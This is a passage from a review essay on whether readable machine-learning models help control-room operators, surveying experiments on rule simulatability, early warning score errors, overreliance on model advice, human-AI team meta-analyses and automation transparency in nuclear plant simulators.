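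People took about a second longer to answer correctly for each extra line of rules, and about six seconds longer for each extra concept, meaning a combination of conditions they had to evaluate before applying a rule. Naming a concept and defining it separately made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than writing it out inside the rule, which the researchers had not expected. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy.

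Complexity may reduce accuracy as well as speed. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty mostly appeared as slower answers. In pilot studies with a time limit or an instruction to hurry, accuracy was much lower. The researchers also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the rest had failed the practice questions. Many of those excluded were probably rushing to get paid, but excluding them still makes the rules look easier to follow than they were.

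People took longer to check whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules than to work one out themselves, by roughly 4 to 16 seconds depending on the experiment. They apparently worked out the answer first and then compared it. An operator checking a displayed output against the model would have to do the same, so displaying the output doesn't save any reading.

The effect of added concepts matters for industrial models because their inputs are often composites, such as New York's "load pocket weight". An engineer who has used that score for years may understand it immediately, but the researchers leave open whether familiarity removes the delay.

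*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) supports the same conclusion with a small survey of 70 undergraduates on a machine-learning course, who used several rule models for credit-card data. They needed less than half as much time with the most compact model as with models from two older methods. Slack and colleagues also cite experiments on apartment prices in which people were best at predicting models whose workings they could see.

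### Short trees and real data

*Rules or Weights?* by Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) is the closest study to a recent replication. People predicted a neural network's output about the quality of wine or whether a mushroom was edible, using a decision tree, a set of linear weights or a mixture of the two. The trees were only two or three questions deep. The researchers analysed data from 340 people, after excluding another 300 who failed a comprehension test.

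People who could see the tree correctly predicted the network's output 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wine. The trees only approximated the network, matching it in 90% of cases, so following one perfectly would have scored 90%. People scored 11 to 15 percentage points below that even with very short trees, which weakens the argument that participants did poorly in Slack's study because its trees were too deep. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the simpler and more complex versions of the model.

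On the mushroom data, people were less accurate with weights (66%) than with trees, probably because the data had more interactions and nonlinear relationships, which trees handle better. But trees were harder to remember. When the researchers hid the tree, accuracy fell to 64% on both datasets, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. In an earlier interview study, one student misremembered a threshold, comparing a value with 0.56 instead of 0.72. A utility that teaches operators a tree during training would also need to keep it on the screen.

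People did much worse when asked to change one input so as to reverse the network's output. On wine, they succeeded 27% of the time with trees and 44% with weights. Some repeated an earlier change. But part of the failure arose because the tree only approximated the network. A person could correctly move a value across the tree's threshold without changing the network's output, because the network's threshold was somewhere else. An inherently explainable model doesn't have this problem, because the thresholds people read are the ones it uses. This result therefore counts against post-hoc approximations more than against readable models.

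Studies like these are slow and expensive, and some researchers now use language models in place of human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that language models can bypass the explanation, in which case a good score would be weak evidence that a person could follow it.

### Trained staff with a scorecard

These participants were laypeople or students. The closest evidence on trained staff using a readable model at work comes from hospitals, where nurses use early warning scores to spot patients who are getting worse. These scores add up points for each vital sign, and a high total triggers an alert.

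*'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) examined one such score on a surgical ward in Oxford. It covered five vital signs, and the chart raised an alert if the total reached 4 or any single sign earned 3 points. Staff had been trained on the chart and had used it for more than a year. Among 13,079 complete sets of observations, 16.9% contained a scoring error. The error rate was 3.0% when a patient who had been scoring zero continued to do so, and 55.3% in the first set after a run of zeros ended.

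Some of that difference is trivial, because five zeros are easy to add correctly. Stable runs of higher scores are a fairer comparison, and their error rate was 27.8%, still only half as high. Staff were most likely to make a mistake just as a patient became unstable, when the score was most useful. Including incomplete sets, they failed to record an alerting score in a third of the cases that called for one.

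Other hospitals have had similar trouble. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a research review, describes a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses calculated a related score correctly.

A computer can do the adding instead. *AutoPEWS* describes a children's hospital that made this change and got more accurate scores. A control room would use a computer from the start, so operators would never make these mistakes. But they would also have less reason to work through the model, which they must do to benefit from its readability.

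### Readable models that are too big

A large decision tree can be impossible to understand as a whole even when each path is easy to follow, so researchers often limit its size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) limits depth to six, following earlier work on compact trees.

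A decision tree of depth d applies at most d tests to any one case, but it can contain up to 2ᵈ − 1 tests. At depth six, that is at most six tests for one case and up to 63 in the whole tree. An operator can trace one recommendation through such a tree fairly easily, but may need to understand much more of it to predict how the model will behave as conditions change overnight. In a generalised additive model, every curve contributes to every output, so tracing even one output involves all the curves.

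The limit of six is a convention, and people still make mistakes below it. Rawshan's participants made many mistakes with trees of two or three questions.

The right size also depends on the problem. A decision tree usually tests one input at a time. Suppose a transformer is in danger whenever its load in per cent plus its oil temperature in degrees exceeds 200. A linear model can express this rule in one line, but a tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary with steps, and a closer approximation takes more steps.

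*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compared methods for replacing a random forest with a readable model, under a common limit on complexity. When the task was to predict a number, the most compact method that produced a usable model needed three or four decisions, while another reached 671 in one simulation. Both methods produce models of a readable type, but nobody could follow one with 671 decisions during a shift.

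### The time available during an alarm

Rawshan and colleagues estimate that tracing one of their trees takes about nine seconds. This is only a rough guide, because it comes from a simulation of human reasoning that allows one second for each item read. Their actual sessions, including the tutorials, averaged 51 minutes for 80 questions, or just under 40 seconds a question.

Either figure would be fine for much of an operator's work. A tool that proposes switching plans for the next 24 hours leaves the operator plenty of time to read. Industry guidance also recommends less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation.

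Operators have less time in an emergency. In 1994 a lightning strike upset the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, and for several hours alarms arrived at more than one every two or three seconds. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the plant exploded. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or one every 4.8 seconds per operator if they split the alarms evenly. Meanwhile, several operators had failed to notice liquid building up in the vessel that eventually overfilled. In Lage's experiments, people took longer to process a single extra concept than these operators had for each alarm.

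Those alarms were not recommendations from a learned model, and a good model might have reduced their number. But an operator reads a model in the same minutes as everything else on the screen. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, gave people alarms every one, four or eight seconds and asked them to pick out the ones that mattered. How well they did depended on the rate of alarms but not on the proportion that mattered. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators should have time to respond before the plant's condition escalates. If responding includes reading a model, the designers have to allow time for that too.

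### Predicting an output and judging it

Simulation experiments hide the model's output because, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) explains, people could otherwise read off the answer instead of inferring it. In a control room, the display shows the output, so the operator rarely needs to predict it but has to decide whether to act on it.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) set out the difference formally in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. Let f(x) be the correct answer for input x and g(x) the model's output. The model's error is then

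z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

A simulation test measures how well someone knows what the model will predict (g). To know when the model is wrong (z), a person also needs to know something about the correct answers (f). The researchers argue that an explanation derived only from g can improve people's knowledge of g, but can't improve their knowledge of f or z unless they bring some knowledge of the task. This applies to readable models as well as post-hoc explanations, because a decision tree is g written out.

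Operators bring knowledge of the task, so readable models can still be useful to them. How useful depends on what the operator knows and whether the model lets them apply it. For example, the ninety-minute forecast in the transformer tree looks wrong only to someone who has heard that the repair crew is late.

The Oxford ward may be an example. When staff wrongly recorded a score that called for an alert, the patient's next set of observations justified a real alert 14.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% after a correct score that called for none. Clifton and colleagues conclude that the staff had noticed deterioration that the score did not capture. But these patients may simply have been nearer to an alert. Wrong alerts probably happened mostly when the true score was close to the threshold, whereas more than two-thirds of the correct scores in the comparison came from stable runs of zeros.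 Telling these explanations apart would require comparing patients with the same true score.

People may also misjudge how well they can predict a system. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures how predictable a system feels, and uses it with 200 people who predicted the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of text. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how often people predicted it correctly. Making the program more random led to worse predictions but did not make it feel less predictable. People who trusted the program more tended to predict it less well. The program was not an inherently explainable model, and the participants were not operators. Even so, a utility that wants to know whether its operators understand a model should test whether they can predict its output, including in cases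 where the model is wrong, rather than rely on asking them.

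## Whether seeing the model helps people catch its mistakes

An operator who can predict what a model will recommend still has to notice when the recommendation is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both abilities in the same people. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some could see the model's weights, and others saw only its output.

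### The apartment model

Every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment on New York's Upper West Side, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. One version of the model used only two of them:

price = $350,000 × (bathrooms) + $1,000 × (square feet) − $260,000

The other version kept these weights and added weights for the remaining six facts. Each version was shown to one group as "clear", with its weights on the screen, and to another as a black box. A fifth group had no model. Both versions accounted for 82% of the variation in prices, and their predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, matched for every test apartment except one. Differences between the four groups with a model therefore came almost entirely from the display, so the study isolates the effect of readability unusually well.

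The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, rated their confidence in it and gave their own estimate of the price. They did not learn the sale prices of these twelve.

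The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a mistake. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Apartment 11 had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the model valued it at

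$350,000 × 3 + $1,000 × 726 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model would have priced the same apartment at $816,000 with one bathroom. The apartment is invented, so it has no true price, but few buyers would pay $700,000 for two extra bathrooms.

### Easier to predict but harder to correct

People who saw the clear two-feature model were much better than the other groups at guessing its predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). The researchers had expected them to follow it more closely, which would have been sensible because the model was more accurate on average than the people using it.

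Seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting its inflated price for apartment 12. Their estimates stayed closer to that price than those of people with a black box (p = 0.003). The effect was fairly small. The paper's statistical tables imply an average gap of about $37,000 on an apartment the model valued at $1.5 million.

For apartment 11, how far people departed from the model's price did not differ significantly between the four groups that had a model (p = 0.379). In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that people with a clear model were further from the actual sale price. These results are hard to reconcile because, when an estimate lies between the sale price and the model's, moving it away from one brings it closer to the other. Estimates outside that range must account for the discrepancy, so apartment 12 is the better evidence.

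Having any model was a disadvantage on the unusual apartments. All four groups with a model gave higher prices for them than the group without one. On apartment 11, the groups with a model did better than the model but worse than the group without one. On ordinary apartments, the model helped considerably.

New York prices might have confused participants, so for the second experiment the researchers divided all prices by ten and recruited 750 new people. This time they predicted that people with a clear model would correct its mistakes less. These participants did correct the model less on apartment 12, by about $7,000 on a valuation of about $150,000 (p < 0.001). On apartment 11 the difference was again not significant (p = 0.069).

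People's confidence in a model was a poor guide to whether they followed it. In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model were more confident in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant. A utility whose operators reported more confidence in a clear model still wouldn't know whether they would use it differently.

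In unplanned analyses of the first two experiments, people who saw the clear eight-feature model were the worst at predicting its output and at estimating prices. The New York feeder model has many more than eight weights.

### Why the weights got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. A screen full of numbers may have stopped people from noticing that the apartment was odd. People may also have anchored, meaning that they stayed near a number they had just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who could see the weights guessed well, so they were looking at a number near $1.5 million. Those with a black box guessed too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they started from a more sensible number.

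The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. They then saw each apartment again with their own earlier estimate and the model's prediction. This let the researchers calculate a standard measure called *weight of advice*:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so their weight of advice is 0.5. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Labelling the black box "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

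With this change, people with a clear model were no longer significantly worse at correcting its mistakes on either unusual apartment, but seeing the weights still gave them no advantage. The change may have helped because people noticed the odd layouts when they had only the apartment to think about, or because their own first estimate was a better anchor, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

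In the fourth experiment, 800 people used only the two-feature model and did not have to guess its predictions, which removed the most likely source of anchoring. For two apartments, half of them saw a red message warning of an "unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms. One was apartment 12 again, and the other had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Among people who did not get the message, those with a clear model again corrected the model less on both apartments (p < 0.001). The message improved people's estimates, and among those who saw it, the difference between clear and black-box models was no longer significant.

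This supports the idea that the weights distracted people, though the researchers did not measure attention directly. They also didn't test whether the message significantly reduced the gap between the two displays. For the 350-square-foot apartment, the remaining difference had a p-value of 0.101, so the message may not have fully solved the problem.

They recommend that designers consider warning users about unusual cases, asking users for their own judgement first, and hiding a model's internals until someone asks to see them. A control room could do all of this with any kind of model. For example, software could warn an operator that the present load and oil temperature rarely occur together in the training data. The researchers knew which apartments in their experiment were unusual, but real software would miss some unusual cases and raise false alarms about others, adding to the many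 alarms control rooms already have.

The clear model was very useful to the researchers. They write that they designed the unusual apartments by looking at its weights, which showed at once that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They had time to study the model and were looking for weaknesses, as an engineer would be, whereas the participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

In a pilot for the third experiment, participants gave their own estimate for each apartment just before seeing the model's. People with the clear two-feature model soon gave estimates closer to the model's, even though they had not yet seen its prediction for that apartment. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the model's weights from earlier apartments. Operators who used a readable model for years might absorb its assumptions in the same way, including the mistaken ones.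 Asking for their judgement before showing them the model's output would then be a less independent check.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer. The paper defines success as the person and the AI together doing better than either would alone.

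Their main example is a maze. If an AI claims that the maze has a way out but gives no explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Solutions to many mathematical problems also take a long time to find but little time to check. The maze check is incomplete, because a bad route doesn't prove that there is no good one.

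If checking is easy enough, even a poor AI can be useful. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, the person alone is right with probability h, and the person can always tell when the AI is right. If they solve the remaining cases themselves, the chance of a correct answer is

a + (1 − a) × h

In Fok and Weld's example, a person who classifies 80% of images correctly gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Together they classify 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of images correctly.

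A model's weights usually don't allow this kind of check, because they show how the model arrived at $1.5 million but not what a buyer would pay. Similarly, a path through the transformer tree can't show whether the overload will last as long as forecast.

Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to the model. This directly challenges Rudin, who claims faithfulness as the main advantage of readable models over post-hoc explanations. Fok and Weld add that using one rather than the other has had no significant effect on people's decisions, and cite two studies. But one of these, the apartment study, compared a readable model with a black box that had no explanation, so it can't show that readable models and post-hoc explanations are equally useful.

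To support their main claim, Fok and Weld classify 29 tasks from published experiments. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, people and AI together beat either alone. In 21 others, including the apartment task, the combination did not beat both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results had been published. Many of the tasks also involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, that nobody could verify at the time, whatever the explanation.

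Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose an obviously bad reason. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. A readable model could similarly show an operator that its recommendation depends on a sensor the operator knows is broken. They think these cases are rare, because an AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons and is sometimes right for bad ones. Such cases may be more common in a plant, where sensors fail and operators often know which ones.

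An operator can check a switching plan for a power grid in a simulator, much as a person can check a route through the maze. It is harder to check that the plan is the best one. Fok and Weld discuss a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest. They expect that drawing the route to that exit would not help people much, while drawing the shortest route to each of the three would. They haven't tested this, but it is a reason to show operators several plans side by side, as GridOptions does.

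They also object to defining appropriate reliance by whether the AI turns out to be right, as the definition of calibrated trust does. Suppose a bank receives two identical loan applications and the AI recommends approving both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By this definition, the bank should have followed the AI once and overruled it once, although it could not tell the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the AI was *expected* to do better than the person. By that standard, an operator who follows a forecast that is usually better than their own judgment has acted reasonably even when the forecast is wrong.

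### Whether checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because people decide whether to engage with them by weighing the effort against the benefit. In five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money on offer all affected how much people relied on the AI's wrong answers. Explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions.

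A simple way to express the idea, though not their own formula, is that a person will check a recommendation when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that it is wrong, L is the loss from missing the error, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that one recommendation in 200 is wrong and that missing the error causes 600 minutes of extra work. A check is then worth up to three minutes. If a readable model shortens the check from five minutes to two, the operator has a reason to do it. But if only one recommendation in 600 is wrong, the check is worth only one minute. As the model improves, its users have less reason to look for its mistakes.

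In a control room, both L and c can be very high. L might be a blackout, which is a strong reason to check, but during a flood of alarms, checking one recommendation takes time away from everything else.

I think this account fits the apartment results somewhat better than Fok and Weld's. The weights couldn't reveal the right price, but people with the clear model had enough information to see that its price was wrong, since the screen showed that the apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms and that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom. The red message improved their estimates even though it only repeated facts already on the screen, so they apparently could have caught the mistake but didn't notice it. They also had little reason to make the effort, because they received a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50 however accurate their estimates were. Paying some of them for accuracy would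 have helped test this explanation.

### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

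Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone, scoring −0.25 with an explanation and −0.21 without one. They did better than people alone, scoring 0.62 with an explanation and 0.65 without. Telling people how confident the AI was made no significant difference either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give less attention to explanations and confidence levels.

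This result is evidence against the idea that explanations generally improve decisions. It is weaker evidence about readable models, because the analysis recorded only whether participants got an explanation, not whether it came from a readable model or was a post-hoc account of an opaque one. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so some explanations may have helped and others done harm even though the average effect was near zero.

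Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

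If so, an operator's knowledge may matter more than whether the model is readable. An operator who has heard about a delayed repair has good reason to overrule the transformer tree. But the same operator probably can't predict better than a model which of a thousand feeders will fail next, and might do harm by adjusting the ranking.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers, with only small checks by people. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second comparison uses only the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone.

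This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). The finding is exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made. It also doesn't apply to readable models, because the analysis excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids. A gain over people alone also doesn't necessarily mean that people caught more mistakes. If an AI is usually better than its users, they will get better results if explanations lead them to follow it more often, even if they also follow it when it is wrong.

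### Alerts from a drone network

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility directly in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. Their participants judged alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones, a task closer to infrastructure than estimating apartment prices. The system used XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. The researchers picked 20 alerts, 14 that the system got right and six that it got wrong.

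The 57 participants formed three equal groups. One saw only the system's verdict. Another also had a dashboard of post-hoc explanations, including SHAP and a tool that showed how changing an input would change the verdict. The third could ask a chatbot about the same explanations. Participants recorded a judgement before and after using their interface.

| Average per participant | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
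|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Keeping a correct judgement when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Accuracy improved with both kinds of explanation, but people who started with the right answer also became much more likely to give it up when the system was wrong. Someone who always agreed with the system would have been right 70% of the time. The dashboard group did only four percentage points better and the chatbot group one point better, so most of the improvement could have come from agreeing more often.

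The experiment had only 19 people in each group. The reported test statistics for reliance also look too large for groups of that size with so much variation, so the exact p-values may be unreliable. The participants had experience with AI, but Nguyen and colleagues don't describe them as working drone operators. A system that is wrong about 30% of its alerts is much less reliable than most operators would tolerate.

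Because the explanations were post hoc, the results don't show what would have happened with a readable model. The researchers had also trained a single decision tree on the same data, and it was 77% accurate, compared with 81% for XGBoost. If the tree was small enough to read, they could have tested the argument for readable models directly by giving it to a fourth group. The 2026 study by Rawshan and colleagues doesn't test that argument either, because its trees only approximated a neural network and it didn't check whether people caught errors.

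### From online participants to operators

Of these studies, the apartment experiments most directly test whether a readable model helps people catch its mistakes, but their participants were laypeople with nothing at stake. Operators have years of training and may have to answer for a bad decision. An operator would probably notice hot oil in a lightly loaded transformer sooner than an online participant noticed that an apartment had too many bathrooms. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between experts and non-experts, but the 2026 meta-analysis found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Experiments with online workers may therefore understate how much professionals would gain.

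Other differences make an operator's task harder. Participants saw one apartment at a time and handled no alarms. If a few weights distracted them, a decision tree could easily distract an operator who is watching several screens. The experiments also contained many more mistakes than a useful system would make. Two of the twelve apartments in the first experiment were unusual, and six of the twenty drone alerts were wrong. An operator who has accepted several hundred correct recommendations in a row has much less reason to examine the next one.

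The type of model may matter too. The apartment experiments used only linear models, in which every weight affects every prediction. A decision tree can display only the two or three questions that apply to the current case, which might leave the operator more attention for the equipment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ with trees and rule lists, or with users who are experts in the field.

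## Experiments with nuclear operators, air traffic controllers and ship navigators

Most experiments with professionals who supervise automated systems, including licensed nuclear operators, varied what the display showed and left the automation unchanged, to test *automation transparency*. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes this as the principle that operators should be able to directly observe automation's responsibilities, abilities, goals and current actions.

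A display can be transparent even if the model behind it is not readable. A control room could run a neural network and still show operators which equipment the network is about to switch, or run the transformer tree and show only the word "transfer". These experiments can therefore show whether professionals do better when they see more of what the automation is doing, but not whether a decision tree would help them more than a neural network. They are still relevant to readable models, because operators would normally see such a model through a display.

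Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses. In human factors, it means that people can see into the automation. In fields such as remote control of robots, it means that the technology works so smoothly that people see through it and forget it is there. The designers of the automatic function involved in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents chose the second kind of transparency. To avoid confusion, Skraaning and colleagues suggest calling the first kind "apparency".

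### Licensed crews in a simulated nuclear plant

The most realistic experiments used simulators that reproduce a whole nuclear plant. At the Norwegian research institute IFE, professional crews operate the simulated plant from a control room while researchers run the scenario and watch from a gallery. Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments with licensed crews in such simulators.

The first two concerned the automation of individual components. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) explain the main types in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. An interlock blocks an action that would be unsafe at that moment. A controller regulates a quantity such as temperature or pressure. Limitations keep the plant within its operating values, and protections keep it within its safety values. A program switches a group of components on or off in a fixed order.

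Each of these functions is simple, but it can still confuse operators who can't see it working. For example, an interlock might hold a valve shut while the display shows only that the valve has not responded. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the components involved, gave details of controllers and programs on dedicated screens, and announced some of the activity in words.

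*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews these experiments alongside others. Operators with transparent displays of component-level automation responded faster to minor and major upsets. They also noticed more deviations in the plant, rated their task as less complex, and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up.

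Operators rated their own awareness of the situation higher with the transparent display in the second experiment but not in the first. In the first, the system announced only which equipment had failed. In the second, some announcements also gave the reason, and ratings improved only with these. This suggests that operators value reasons, as advocates of readable models claim. But the announcements explained why equipment had failed, not why a system made a recommendation, which is what a path through a decision tree explains.

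An earlier paper, *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Skjerve, Strand and Saarni, 2002), describes what appear to be the same two simulator experiments, but is less favourable to the first. Licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction, using a display that either showed explicitly what the automation was doing or left them to infer it. The first experiment found no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but it suggested specific changes to the display. The second found a clear effect. If these are the same experiments, the benefit depended a good deal on how the designers presented the information.

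In the third experiment, the automation itself carried out the operating procedures for a cold start-up of the plant, while the crew monitored it and stepped in when something interrupted it. With the ordinary display, operators had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings. The transparent display added two screens showing where the automation was in a sequence, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts.

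The extra screens gave operators more information about the automation but brought no clear benefit. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the screens made no difference to the crews' awareness of the plant, their workload, how well they achieved their goals or how they rated their own performance. Operators with the extra screens also noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often.

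### Why the third experiment differed

One possible reason is that operators looking at the new screens were not looking at the plant. The model's weights may have distracted people in the apartment-price experiments in a similar way. If the screens did distract operators, moving the information next to the equipment might solve the problem. But the transparent displays in the first two experiments also included some dedicated screens, so separate screens can't be the whole explanation.

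The new screens may also have reassured operators. A list of completed and planned actions makes the automation look in control, so checking the plant seems less necessary. Moving the list elsewhere on the display would not help and might make this worse.

The operators' task had also changed. In the first two experiments, they ran the plant themselves, so they needed to know what an interlock or controller was doing to the same equipment. In the third, the automation ran the plant, and they could follow the start-up from the readings without knowing which step came next.

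Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2009 simulator study that is probably this third experiment. It too varied the transparency of automation, which took the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power. It also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity. With so many changes at once, noise could easily mask a modest benefit, though this doesn't explain why operators noticed fewer deviations.

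The operators in 2009 were also unfamiliar with automation that controlled the whole plant. With more practice, they might have learned when to look at the new screens. But people who don't know a system have the most to learn from a display that explains it, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the lack of benefit very well.

There may also have been little room for improvement, since crews that can already follow the plant gain little from more information about the automation. The researchers expected such extensive automation to leave operators "out of the loop", meaning that they would lose track of the plant and perform badly when they had to take over. After searching the data and having experts examine 17 probable cases, they concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

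The experiment can't separate these reasons. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency seems to help with component-level automation and that designers should be cautious about assuming the same for automation that acts as an agent. Many proposed uses of AI in infrastructure, such as planning switching across a whole region, are closer to the third experiment. The transformer tree is closer to the first two, because a display could show "load above rating, oil above 95 °C" beside the transformer. This is encouraging for readable models, since a model for a single component is also more likely to be short enough to read.

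Results from simpler settings are a poor guide to what will happen in a nuclear control room. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a well-known pattern in which more automation helps people with routine work but makes them worse at handling failures. Two other experiments on automated nuclear procedures did not show this pattern. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect people's response to failures, their awareness or their workload. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, which may partly explain the result.

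### Situation awareness and workload

*Situation awareness* means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Supporters of transparency hope it will improve all three, while critics worry that the extra information will create more work.

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical settings, published between 2000 and early 2021. Of the nine that measured situation awareness, some found that transparency improved it, others found no effect, and none found that it got worse. Only two of the 17 found an increase in workload. In one, people rated the task as more physically demanding, apparently because they had more text to read. In the other, people's eyes rested longer on the display.

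The review concludes that transparency is promising when people respond to a system's proposals or supervise it and take over when necessary, but less so when they only monitor it. These findings may not apply to control rooms, because over half the experiments were military, only one paper came from the nuclear industry, and 12 of the 17 studies tested non-experts, mostly students or members of the public.

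Some researchers measure awareness by pausing the task and asking people factual questions about it, and others by asking people to rate their own awareness. In one experiment that used both methods, transparency improved people's answers but not their ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the ratings may measure confidence more than awareness. This weakens the finding about awareness from the second nuclear experiment, which relied on ratings, but not the findings that operators responded faster and noticed more deviations.

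Eight of the 17 studies designed their displays around the same model, which divides transparency into three levels. The first covers the system's goals and actions, the second its reasoning, and the third its predictions and how uncertain they are. Skraaning and colleagues think it would be premature to treat the model as validated. They found that different researchers, and sometimes the same researchers within one design, assigned the same information to different levels. Performance did not always improve from one level to the next. Effects on situation awareness were small or absent, and most effects on workload were not significant.

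A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues was more positive. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the meta-analysis found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and improved situation awareness. But transparency also made people depend more on the automation, much as explanations did in the drone-alert experiment.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

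*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) looked at correct and incorrect advice separately. The participants, 131 undergraduates with an average age of 20, chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. They received course credit and up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance.

The choice depended on how quickly each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. Each mission gave these factors different weights, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. Conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's figures. A program called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles, and participants had 25 seconds to accept its advice or choose the other vehicle. The advice was right 75% of the time, and participants learned after each mission whether it had been right.

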